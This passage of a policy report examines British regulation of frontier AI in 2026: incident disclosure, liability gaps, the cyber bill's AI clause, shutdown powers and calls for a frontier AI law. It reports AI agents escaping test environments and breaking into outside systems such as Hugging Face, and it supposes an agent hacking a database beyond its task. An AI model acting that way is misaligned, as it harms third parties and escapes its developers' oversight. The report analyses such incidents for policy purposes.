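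A better reply is that the companies disclosed and repaired the problems. Nobody was about to expose Anthropic's incidents, so its decision to look for and publish them is evidence of good faith. OpenAI removed the internal research model from general use, delayed some of its training, restricted internet access and spent more on monitoring. A month after its disclosure, Anthropic set out further changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). No British law obliged the companies to spend the time and money that these repairs took.

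Voluntary disclosure is less reassuring as a system. It reached Hugging Face quickly, when the company had already announced the attack, but was slow to reach Australia, which knew nothing. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Some of the people running those models will be less able to detect an incident and will have less reason to disclose it.

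### A trial that found little benefit for novices

Critics of frontier AI often warn of a different danger, that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Some evidence on this danger suggests caution about alarming claims. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested part of the claim in a laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks like those involved in producing a virus.

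In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference of about one person. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The trial is still better evidence than a written exam, on which models score well, because the novices probably struggled partly for lack of practical skill, which a written exam doesn't test.

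The models in the trial dated from mid-2025 and are now several generations old. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, according to the model's September 2026 system card. In November the company judged that its newer Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. Companies set such thresholds as a precaution, and crossing one does not show that a novice would now succeed in the lab. The trial is therefore still a good reason to doubt confident claims about 2025, but it is weak evidence of what a determined amateur could do with a model from late 2026.

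Progress in cyber security is easier to establish, because an agent can attack a computer without doing any physical work. The July incidents happened on real systems, and AISI's tests have since shown much stronger abilities. The biology trial is not a reason to dismiss that evidence.

### Who answers for an agent

The argument from accountability is separate from the argument about danger. Someone who thinks agents will rarely cause a disaster may still want to know who pays when an agent causes damage.

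The developer that trained the model, the business that deployed it in a product, and the user who gave it a task could each be responsible. OpenAI played all three roles in its tests, so nobody could seriously dispute that the agents were its own. Anthropic's case was more complicated because it and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the internet connection. Anthropic chose to handle the repairs as if it were responsible.

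Commercial use will produce harder cases. Suppose a user asks an agent for a report on local rents, and it breaks into a letting agency's database to get the figures. The user never asked for a break-in. The business that deployed the agent may say it could not have predicted one, and the developer may say the business gave the agent too much freedom. Each could have a point, and the letting agency might have to sue all three to find out who is liable.

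English law does not treat an AI agent as a person, so nobody can sue or prosecute the agent. An employer usually has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if the employer was not at fault, but that rule does not cover software. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law in England and Wales, warned in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) of "liability gaps", in which nobody is legally responsible for harm that an AI system causes.

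### What a British victim could claim

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American developer's test and breaks into the computers of a chain of dental clinics in England. It copies patients' records and disables the booking system for three days. The clinics and their patients would have several possible ways to seek redress.

| Route | What it offers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Prosecution for hacking | Prosecutors must generally prove that a person knew the access or interference was unauthorised |
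| Negligence | Compensation for harm caused by carelessness | The clinics must show that the developer owed them a duty of care; courts rarely compensate purely financial losses |
| Data protection law | Compensation for patients, including for distress; ICO fines | Patients must prove their own harm; the developer may deny being responsible for data that its agent took |
| Consumer Protection Act 1987 | Compensation for some injuries and damage caused by a defective product, without proof of carelessness | The Act may not cover software supplied on its own, and does not cover damage to business property |
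| Contract | Whatever the developer promised its customers | The clinics are not its customers |

Ministers can therefore correctly say that computer misuse and negligence law already exist. However, the Computer Misuse Act suits the attack on the DWP much better than a laboratory accident. If police find the attackers, their use of AI will be no defence. But a developer that believed its test was sealed off did not know that its agents were entering anybody's computers, and carelessness alone is not enough for a conviction.

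A negligence claim is the clinics' best chance of compensation from the developer, and the companies' own reports have strengthened it. Since OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as a "warning shot" for the world, it has been much harder for a developer to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an escape than it was in early 2026. The clinics would still have trouble recovering three days of lost income, because the law treats lost income differently from physical damage. They would also need to know whom to sue. A court can order a developer to hand over its logs, but the clinics could not start a case if the agent left no clear trace and the company said nothing.

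The patients might find it easier to sue the clinics, which had a duty to keep their records secure. That could be fair if the clinics had used weak passwords. But small British businesses would then pay first for an accident in a large American company's laboratory, and would have to decide whether they could afford to sue that company.

Other laws show how legislators can simplify such claims. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car generally pays the victim of an accident, who does not have to work out why the software failed. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The EU has extended its product liability rules to software, including AI, for products sold from 9 December 2026, although an agent that escapes from an internal test may not count as a product on the market. The insurance model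 would be hard to apply to agents, because every car has a registered keeper and must have insurance, whereas anyone can run an open-weight agent anonymously. It would be more practical for the companies that train frontier models, because they are few, easy to identify and could afford the premiums.

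## The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill: the first powers over AI developers

The government introduced its cyber security bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). Ministers had not written it with AI developers in mind. After AI agents began breaking into other organisations' systems in 2026, ministers tabled a new clause on 19 October that would let the state inspect some developers and make them test their models, which AISI can only ask them to do.

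### What the bill was for

The bill updates 2018 regulations that cover energy, transport, healthcare, drinking water and digital infrastructure. Large providers in these fields must secure their computer systems and report serious incidents. Each field has its own regulator, so the scheme resembles Britain's approach to AI, but these regulators can enforce the rules with fines.

Ministers wanted cyber security rules to cover more companies. According to Westminster Brief, the minister who opened the Lords debate on 14 July named data centres, large load controllers and managed service providers. A managed service provider runs IT for other companies, so an attacker who gets into one may reach all its customers. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that a load controller manages the electricity flowing to appliances such as car chargers and heating systems.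 The bill covers load controllers that control at least 300 megawatts.

The bill also lets a regulator designate a "critical supplier". As introduced, it set four conditions:

1. The company supplies goods or services directly to an essential service, or to certain other companies that the bill regulates.
2. It relies on computer systems to do so.
3. An incident affecting those systems could disrupt the service.
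4. The disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or on daily life.

The government's examples, according to Travers Smith, include companies that supply diagnostics to the NHS or chemicals to water companies. The NHS can depend heavily on one supplier. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals, and the hospitals had to postpone more than 10,000 appointments.

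A critical supplier can be small. Narayan told MPs in February 2026 that size was an imperfect measure of risk and that the critical supplier route could bring in smaller providers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026). An open-weight model from a small laboratory can also end up in an important system, though Narayan was not talking about AI.

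The bill as introduced shortened the deadlines for reporting an incident to 24 hours for a first notice and 72 hours for a full one. It also covered incidents that could have caused serious disruption but did not. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches was £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. For disobeying a national security direction from ministers, the maximum was £17 million or 10%.

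### From technology-neutral rules to an AI clause

MPs tried to add AI to the bill eight months before ministers did. In February the Conservative science spokesman, Ben Spencer, proposed that companies reporting an incident should have to say whether it involved a new kind of failure in a machine learning system, including a failure caught in time. The minister replied that the bill applied regardless of the technology involved, and Spencer withdrew the amendment, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026).

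That was a reasonable answer for ordinary incident reports. A water company has to report a serious failure whether the cause is a hacker, a flood or a chatbot. But under technology-neutral rules, the report comes from the company that suffered the incident, which may not know why the model behaved as it did. The bill did not require a report from the developer, which is more likely to know.

In August ministers proposed stronger powers over the technology that essential services buy. *UK essential-services providers face tech supplier curbs under cyber bill tweaks* (Howse, 2026) reported that the government could ban these services from installing products it considered a national security risk. The government could also order them to remove, disable or modify products they already had, and require them to refer some purchases for review. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott,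 2026) linked the changes to rising attacks on critical infrastructure. The official text, in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), limits such directions to "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests".

Another, more ambitious proposal on the August list would have made regulated AI services prove that they could neither carry out nor support attacks on critical infrastructure, according to MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026). No developer of a general-purpose model could honestly prove this, because models that are good at finding weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders. A duty to test for such abilities and reduce the risk is much more realistic.

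By 12 October ministers had come round to much of Spencer's idea. Narayan told Parliament they were considering how to identify and report near misses, and how to investigate AI incidents so that organisations could share the lessons. He mentioned loss of control as well as cyberattacks. He promised to consult parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services. The government tabled its clause a week later.

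### What the clause would let the state do

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the powers are meant to help understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical article for the website UnHerd, Smith (2026) writes that the government could inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require developers to test their own models. It could impose sanctions on a developer that refused.

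Both descriptions could be accurate, although they suggest very different laws. Ministers may intend to use the clause mainly after incidents, but its wording allows them to do more. A future government could use the wider powers without a new Act of Parliament, so Smith is right to judge the clause by what it permits.

Smith explains that a developer could come under these powers as a critical supplier if its model is used by an organisation the bill regulates, such as an energy company or a data centre. Training a frontier model would not be enough by itself. The clause could therefore cover the developer of an old or modest model that controls something important, while the developer of the most capable model in the world could fall outside it if no essential service depended on that model.

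Much of the detail will come later. Telecompaper reports that ministers plan to make secondary legislation and consult industry. They will have to decide what counts as a near miss, how quickly a developer must report one, which tests it must run, who pays, and who carries out the government's tests. Ofgem, the energy regulator, understands power grids but has little experience of testing language models, so it would probably need AISI's help. Even after royal assent, the bill would not require any developer to hand over a model until ministers make these regulations.

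The October changes also allow information to be shared abroad only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). That could reassure American developers, who would not want a British regulator to share details of a model's weaknesses more widely.

### An energy company and a foreign model

Suppose an energy company uses an AI model to control when large grid batteries charge and discharge. A foreign developer published the model's parameters, and a British contractor adapted it for the company. One winter evening, the model misreads a faulty sensor and disconnects the batteries as demand peaks. Staff take over within minutes and nobody loses power.

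The energy company would have to report this near miss if it could have seriously disrupted supply. Ofgem could then ask the company and its contractor what had happened. If they could not explain the model's behaviour, Ofgem might want to question the developer, but it would first need to bring the developer within the bill's scope.

Smith thinks the critical-supplier route could reach the developer of an open-weight model, but the original conditions fit this case badly. If the contractor downloaded the model free from Hugging Face, it is doubtful that the developer supplied anything "directly" to the energy company. The third condition is also a problem because the model runs on the energy company's computers, so the developer's own systems could fail completely without affecting the batteries. A developer that sold the company a support contract and regular updates would be much easier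 to designate. Ministers would need to clarify the rule for free downloads, or the first developer they designated would have a good argument in court.

If Ofgem succeeded, it or ministers could use the new powers to inspect the developer's records and make the developer test how the model responds to false sensor readings. If the test revealed a fault, the developer could publish a corrected version. But it could not change the copy in the energy company's control room, so somebody in Britain would have to install the correction and check that it worked.

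| Company | What the state could require | How easily it could enforce this |
|---|---|---|
| Energy company | Report the incident; secure its systems; under the August amendments, disable or modify the model if it threatens national security | Easily, because the company operates in Britain and Ofgem already regulates it |
| British contractor | Secure its systems and report incidents, if it is large enough to count as a managed service provider or a regulator designates it | Fairly easily |
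| Foreign developer | Allow an inspection; test the model; provide information | Easily if it has a British business; otherwise with great difficulty |

Travers Smith notes that the bill can cover companies that are not established in Britain. Enforcing it against them is harder. A developer with a London office and British customers would probably comply with an order, because British courts can reach its staff and income. A university laboratory or start-up with neither could ignore the order, and US courts do not generally enforce foreign fines. Ofcom met this problem when it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to answer its questions, and the site's lawyer said it would not pay.

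Foreign governments could also obstruct British demands and inspections. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, so a Chinese developer might need Beijing's permission to answer some British demands. The American government could object to inspections. It had asked companies to withhold models from AISI only a month before ministers tabled the clause.

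The most useful power in this example is therefore the one over the energy company. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released, but a regulator can find the copy that runs a particular set of batteries and have it switched off. An energy company that knows this could happen has a strong reason to choose its supplier carefully. It might insist on a contract requiring the developer to provide test results, and a British court would be more likely to enforce that contract against the developer than a foreign court would be to collect a fine.

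### The emergency shutdown power

Some MPs and peers wanted ministers to have the power to shut down AI systems. At the bill's report stage in the Commons in June, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment giving the government "last-resort powers". The text, reproduced in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would have let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems used there, in "an AI security or operational emergency". The Commons did not add it to the bill.

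Lord Clement-Jones took up the idea in the Lords. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 7 September that he called the powers a "vital safety net" that could stop a runaway system before it compromised important infrastructure. The bill was then in Grand Committee, where peers do not vote and a single objection can stop an amendment, so his proposal had little chance at that stage without ministers' support.

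On 4 September Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring a different power, looking at ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. The clause ministers tabled in October, as Smith describes it, does not include the emergency switch that Clement-Jones wanted.

There is a good case for having such a power ready. Officials who discover that an agent is spreading through hospital computers will not have time to wait for Parliament to pass a bill, and Ofcom's experience with Grok showed how slow court orders can be. A legal power also makes data centres more likely to work out in advance how to isolate one customer's systems.

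But a British switch would work only on computers in Britain, so it would not stop a model running in Virginia or one that had already copied itself abroad. Switching off a whole data centre could also cut off hospitals and banks unconnected to the emergency, and data centres are among the essential services the bill is meant to protect. A power to isolate a particular system would do less damage, although officials would need to know which system was responsible. The August power to make an essential service disable a product is closer to that kind of power, and probably more useful in most emergencies.

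Another objection, in Kelly's headline, is that a switch solves only half the problem if British firms still rely on foreign technology. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that in June MPs rejected, by 255 votes to 77, a clause that would have required a strategy to reduce the risks of this dependence. Britain can more safely order an energy company to stop using a foreign model if the company has an alternative.

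### Little time for scrutiny

The AI clause was added to the bill very late. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, MPs first debated the bill on 6 January, examined it in detail in February and finished with it on 16 June. The Commons committee received about 40 written submissions, including ones from Microsoft, Cloudflare, National Grid and the campaign group PauseAI UK, but none could comment on the AI clause because it was not yet in the bill.

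Peers also held their main debate and their first two Grand Committee sittings before ministers tabled the clause. Smith wrote on 24 October that the following Monday would probably be the only real chance to scrutinise it in either House. Because ministers added it in the Lords, MPs could consider it only when the bill returned to them with the Lords' other changes, and such debates are usually short.

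Ministers can reply that the risk had changed. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed most of the agent incidents after MPs had finished with the bill, and a new bill could have taken more than a year. Narayan had also told Parliament a week earlier that changes were coming. These are fair reasons to add a clause, but not to give it such wide powers. In October, ministers could have taken a narrow power to investigate incidents and asked for the rest in a later bill.

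The promised consultation will help only with the details. Parliament can normally accept or reject secondary legislation but cannot amend it. If ministers put incident reporting and compulsory tests in the same regulations, MPs who supported the reporting but opposed the tests would have to accept or reject both.

### How much ministers could decide for themselves

Peers had complained about ministers' discretion before there was an AI clause. The bill lets ministers issue codes of practice and change, by regulations, how much consultation and parliamentary scrutiny those codes receive. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee* lists Clement-Jones's proposal to remove the second power, which followed a recommendation from the Lords committee that examines powers given to ministers. The committee had reported in July, three months before the AI clause.

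Wide powers are easier to justify in this field than in most, because a detailed list of tests would soon be out of date. But even if the clause leaves the choice of test to experts, the Act could still require a regulator to have evidence of a serious risk, give reasons, and let the developer appeal. British ministers could then avoid the mistake the American government made in June, when it ordered Anthropic to restrict two models without giving it any of these protections.

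### Foreign firms and open models

Smith, like Reynolds, worries mainly that powers over foreign developers could make it harder for Britain to get their models. To show what defenders could lose, she cites a weakness in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. Somebody had used OpenAI's tools to find it a few days earlier. Smith also cites GovAI's study of delayed releases, but the study gives her limited support because it is mostly about data protection law.

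The clause does create a risk of this kind. A developer that wanted to avoid designation could sell its model in Britain but forbid its use by energy companies and hospitals, the organisations that most need help finding weaknesses in their software. Large developers would be unlikely to give up such customers over a few tests, but they might if the regulations let officials demand anything they liked.

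Open-weight developers often do not know who is using their models and could not stop an energy company from downloading one. It seems unfair to make a small team in another country pay for tests because of a choice it had no part in. Some developers might add a licence term that bans use in essential services, but this would protect the developer more than the public.

The conditions for designating a critical supplier give some protection, since a serious disruption must be possible and regulators must coordinate first. A better rule would place the main testing duty on the company that puts an open model into a control system. That company knows what the model will be connected to and can test it with the actual sensors and batteries. The original developer should still have to report serious faults it discovers, because other users may have the same problem.

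### A limited move away from light-touch regulation

Developers covered by the clause would face orders rather than requests, and a critical supplier that refused an inspection would risk sanctions. That is a substantial change from the white paper's approach.

In other ways the clause follows the old approach closely. Existing regulators would remain in charge of their own sectors, and a developer would come under the rules if its model were used in an essential service. Developers would not need a licence or official approval before releasing a model. This explains how Reynolds could in December reject compulsory testing before release, although his government had asked in October for powers to require tests. Ministers were willing to test a model that ran part of the electricity grid, but not to make every frontier developer submit its models before release.

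In practice the difference could shrink. Hospitals, energy companies and data centres use many of the leading models, so regulators might eventually designate most of the large developers. Because they would designate a company as well as its model, they would not need a new designation for each release. If the regulations then allowed tests of a developer's newest models, Britain would have something close to a frontier AI law without having debated one. The effect would be much smaller if regulators could test only the product an essential service was using.

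The narrower version would not cover much of what happened in 2026. OpenAI's internal research model, for example, was not running any essential service when it helped to break into Hugging Face. The bill's rules for essential services do not cover government departments, so they would not have applied to the Department for Work and Pensions when it was attacked in November. Food companies are outside the bill too, and Narayan wrote to MPs in July to explain why.

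The clause also weakens Reynolds's claim that Britain should avoid "a legal step" for fear of losing access to models. Ministers had already proposed such a step, and it applied to foreign developers. Once the regulations are in force, how those developers respond will be better evidence of whether his fear is justified than any release delayed by data protection law.

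## The frontier AI bill: promised in 2024, urged by MPs in 2026, resisted by ministers

Ministers added their clause on AI developers to a cyber security bill written for other purposes. Labour had come to power in July 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 the government had neither introduced a bill on frontier AI itself nor given a date for one.

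### How the promise slipped

The promise became vaguer within a fortnight of the election. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The list of about 40 bills published with the speech did not include an AI bill.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, still planned a narrow law. In November 2024 he said it would come the following year, and ControlAI recalls him saying that Labour would work to make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. Such a law would have let the state enforce promises the companies had already made at Seoul.

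Ministers postponed the bill twice in 2025. In February the Guardian reported that they had put it back to the summer because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the paper reported a further delay of at least a year, because ministers now wanted one comprehensive bill that would also settle how AI companies may use copyrighted work. That question had little to do with the safety rules, but it divided technology companies and artists, and ministers had just had a long dispute with the Lords over it.

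That autumn, lawyers still understood the bill to be in development, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI emergencies*. It summarised a warning from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank, that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and that voluntary commitments were "imperfect and fragile".

By spring 2026 ministers were mostly defending the existing system. In April an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Although the question was about a few dangerous systems, Narayan repeated that the vast majority of systems should be regulated at the point of use, and said AISI's role was to build up evidence about the risks.

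The King's Speech of 2026 did not include a frontier AI bill either. On 4 June Westminster Brief quoted Lord Holmes, the Conservative peer who had asked about the Growth Lab, criticising the government's "wait-and-see, voluntary and so-called domain-specific approach".

By September Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. He gave AI more prominence, and Narayan began attending Cabinet. The summer's incidents also gave MPs a new reason to ask about a law. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the break-in at Hugging Face (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 30 November Burnham indicated to a committee of senior MPs that countries should agree common principles before Britain legislated further, according to Business Quarter's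 *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Ministers have therefore given at least four reasons for waiting: American policy, copyright, the merits of regulating at the point of use, and now an international agreement. Circumstances changed over this period, so the changing reasons may not be excuses. Kyle announced his timetable in the week Trump won the presidential election, and no minister in 2024 expected the White House to interfere with AISI's testing. Jonathan Reynolds's objection that no single country can pass such a law is harder to explain this way, because most of the leading developers were already American when Labour made its promise.

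### What the committee found missing

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has made the most detailed case for a law. It has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, and its chair is the Labour MP Liam Byrne. On 13 October it heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AISI and senior officials appeared last.

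The committee finished its report four weeks later and published it on 18 November. That was quick for such a technical subject, though members had also taken evidence on AI in April and plan to publish more reports. They found ten gaps in British policy, in five groups.

| What the state needs to do | Gaps the committee found | What happens now |
|---|---|---|
| Set acceptable risk | No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | Each developer sets its own thresholds |
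| See inside companies | No legal power to get access to models; no compulsory incident reporting; too little protection for whistleblowers | AISI asks for access; developers mostly decide what to report and when |
| Check claims | No independent verification; no duty to produce safety evidence before release | Developers test their own models and choose what to publish |
| Contain or stop a model | Too few controls on training and internal use; no power to restrict or halt deployment; too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Ministers can ask a developer to hold a model back |
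| Provide redress | Inadequate rules on liability | Victims rely on negligence and other general law |

The gap about acceptable risk comes first because the other gaps depend on it. A regulator cannot sensibly stop a model for being too dangerous until somebody has decided how much danger is too much. The government has defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, according to *AI safety*, a Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). That definition doesn't rank the harms or set a tolerable level of risk, and Rough notes that people still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are.

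Britain has set such limits in other fields. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, proposed treating an industrial activity as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people was above one in 5,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance for a chemical plant because they know how often valves and pumps fail.

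Nobody can do the same for a frontier model. If there is no useful data on the parts, the only evidence is how long the whole system has run without a disaster. As a rule of thumb, statisticians can be 95% confident that the yearly chance of an event is below 3/*n* after *n* years without one. To show that the chance was below one in 5,000, they would therefore need:

3 × 5,000 = 15,000 years without a disaster

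Developers replace their models within months, so a legal limit on frontier AI would have to apply to something testers can measure, such as whether a model can break out of a secure test environment or give real help to someone making a weapon.

Companies already set thresholds of this kind in their safety frameworks, but the committee says the government must ultimately decide which risks society should accept, because it is accountable to Parliament. That is persuasive even if every company has chosen well, because the people who would suffer from a mistake had no part in the decision. Ministers would still need the companies' technical knowledge to choose sensible limits.

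To know what happens inside AI companies, the state would need a right to examine models and a law requiring developers to report incidents. Ministers' cyber clause would provide some of this, but only for developers that supply an essential service. Better protection for whistleblowers could help uncover problems that inspections and incident reports miss. British law already protects employees who report a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health or safety. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe might be protected on the last ground. But if the developer has no legal duty to make the model safe, there may be no breach to report, and Britain has no frontier AI regulator to receive the complaint.

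The committee wants to require developers to produce evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, and to have someone independent verify that evidence. Today a company can limit what outsiders learn even when it gives them access. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) records telling Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions are sensible, but a law could let the public read the redacted version and a regulator read the full one.

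The power to restrict or halt a model would make the biggest difference. A minister or regulator could use it to stop a British launch, so it is the power developers have most reason to fear. For an open-weight model, the power would be useless unless officials could use it before release, so developers of such models might in practice need permission to release them. The committee notes that Chinese companies produce more and more of these models, and a British order would have little effect on a company with no business in Britain.

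### Five approaches, including a duty to prevent harm

The committee doubts that any single law would be enough. It describes five approaches that may all be necessary:

- specific laws and regulations for known risks;
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies for individuals;
- criminal offences for people who misuse models to do harm;
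- international cooperation, leading to a convention on AI safety.

Britain has already tried some of these. The offence of supplying a "nudification" tool is a specific law for a known risk, but it took a scandal to bring that risk to Parliament's attention. Offences for misuse deter criminals from using an agent to attack a hospital, but they don't address accidents, such as an agent escaping from a laboratory.

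The duty to prevent harm is meant to cover risks that Parliament has not listed, much like the general duty in workplace safety law. Until the 1970s, Britain had separate, detailed rules for factories, mines and other workplaces, which did not always cover new kinds of work. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 added a general duty on employers to protect their workers, and others whom the work could affect, as far as is reasonably practicable. An employer charged with breaching this duty has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

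A similar duty on AI developers would fit the summer's incidents well. Hugging Face was the kind of outsider the 1974 Act protects, and OpenAI would have had to show that it could not reasonably have sealed its tests better. Lawyers would not have needed to decide whether an agent in training was a "product" or whether anyone had "used" it. Parliament would also not have to predict what a model might do next, as it would with detailed rules, which go out of date when those predictions are wrong.

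But employers know roughly what the 1974 Act requires because the HSE has published guidance and inspected workplaces for half a century. AI developers would have no such record to consult. Until a court decided what was reasonable, cautious companies might delay harmless products and careless companies might release risky ones. The government could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a code based on the safety frameworks that developers already have.

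The committee asks ministers for a strategy that explains how existing and new laws would fit together. The request is fair because the duties on chatbots, the cyber clause and any frontier law could all apply to the same model in 2027.

### Who would enforce it

The committee stresses that AISI is not a regulator, and it wants to protect the voluntary cooperation AISI depends on. This suggests that a separate body should hold the new powers to enforce the duty.

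In 2025, Ritchie and colleagues had proposed a regulator that would oversee the development of the most advanced AI and leave its uses to existing regulators. Its approach would be flexible and based on principles. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues had explained how principles differ from rules in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). A principle might require frontier systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular published procedure. A rule is easier to check, but a company can obey it and still be unsafe if the procedure is out of date. The paper recommended starting with principles, supervising companies closely, and adding rules as people learned what worked.

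This approach resembles the duty to prevent harm, and would bind only a few companies. It depends heavily on good supervisors. A regulator with 30 inexperienced staff could not argue with OpenAI about whether a system was safe and secure, and would probably accept whatever the company proposed. Ritchie and colleagues also recommended defences against the dangers of AI tools for designing biological molecules. A frontier regulator might never see some of these tools.

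Lord Holmes wants a body with a much wider remit. He introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in 2023 and again in 2025 as a private member's bill, one proposed by a backbencher rather than the government. Holmes (2026), in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, describes an AI Authority that would coordinate existing regulators, find gaps between them and monitor risks to the whole system. The bill would also write into law principles much like those in the 2023 white paper.

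The Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in September, when its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the law across the whole supply chain (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The government replied on 20 November by emphasising the continuing role of existing specialist regulators.

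| Proposal | What the body would oversee | What it would do | Effect on existing bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ritchie and colleagues | Development of the most advanced AI | Enforce broad principles | They keep responsibility for how people use AI |
| ControlAI | Frontier models | Set and enforce safety standards | AISI becomes the regulator |
| Holmes | AI across the economy | Coordinate, look for gaps and monitor risks | They keep their powers and gain a coordinator |
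| Joint Committee on Human Rights | The whole AI supply chain | Set policy, monitor and enforce | They would have to share their fields with a new regulator |

The government's reply is a much stronger objection to the joint committee's proposal than to that of Ritchie and colleagues, because only the committee's would overlap much with the existing regulators. Holmes's proposed authority would help when two regulators disagree about an AI agent that makes payments, but it could not order OpenAI to do anything because it would only coordinate.

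The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* is more cautious. The institute thinks a frontier AI regulator "may eventually be needed", and notes that some people would delay it because safety standards are still immature. In the meantime, Parliament could give ministers temporary powers, which would be quicker than setting up a regulator but less independent. The institute also asks ministers to publish a clear timeline, which they have not done.

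Sobel has also proposed banning some AI development instead of supervising it. On 8 September he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). It would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, a hypothetical form of AI that could surpass people and escape their control. He used a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law, and bills introduced this way very rarely pass without the government's help.

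Figueiredo (2026) reported the same day, in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that ministers would not support the bill but were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. A ban on superintelligent AI would be hard to enforce because no such system exists to compare a model with. A regulator would have to forbid something that comes earlier and is easier to measure, and would then have to decide where to set the threshold, as with any other frontier model.

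### Whether one country can regulate frontier AI

Reynolds's main objection was that no single country could pass a frontier AI law. Constantin reports that Reynolds sees much of the AI race as competition between the United States and China. Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

They are partly talking about different laws. Parliament can decide which models companies may sell to British hospitals and banks, even though it cannot slow the development of frontier AI everywhere. Foreign carmakers similarly have to meet British safety standards to sell cars in Britain, wherever they build them.

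Risks that arise in a foreign laboratory before a model goes on sale fall between the two. Parliament could require any developer that wants to sell in Britain to report serious incidents from its internal tests. This would rely on the company's wish to sell there, which brings back Reynolds's worry about losing access to models. The committee itself describes the American and Chinese companies as outside Britain's "jurisdictional reach", which supports his argument.

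However, Reynolds's warning about having rules with nobody to regulate is overstated. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading developers, was founded in London in 2010 and still has its headquarters and many of its staff there, within reach of British courts. His own government had also tabled the cyber clause, which Smith describes as giving it powers over AI companies anywhere in the world. Ministers evidently think that Parliament can create such powers, though they may doubt that they are wise for every frontier model.

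California and New York have passed frontier AI laws without waiting for Congress or other countries. Many of the companies have offices and staff in those states, which gives the states an advantage that Britain lacks. Ritchie and colleagues observe that Britain lacks the United States' direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. This weaker position is a better reason for Britain to copy the duties other countries impose on AI companies than to impose none.

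### Whether to wait for the G20

Burnham's argument is more ambitious than Reynolds's. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, for 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on AI safety at their summit that November. He calls the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact and has offered four principles for it:

1. People should be able to control AI at every level, notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
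2. Developers should be open about what they know and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts should check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
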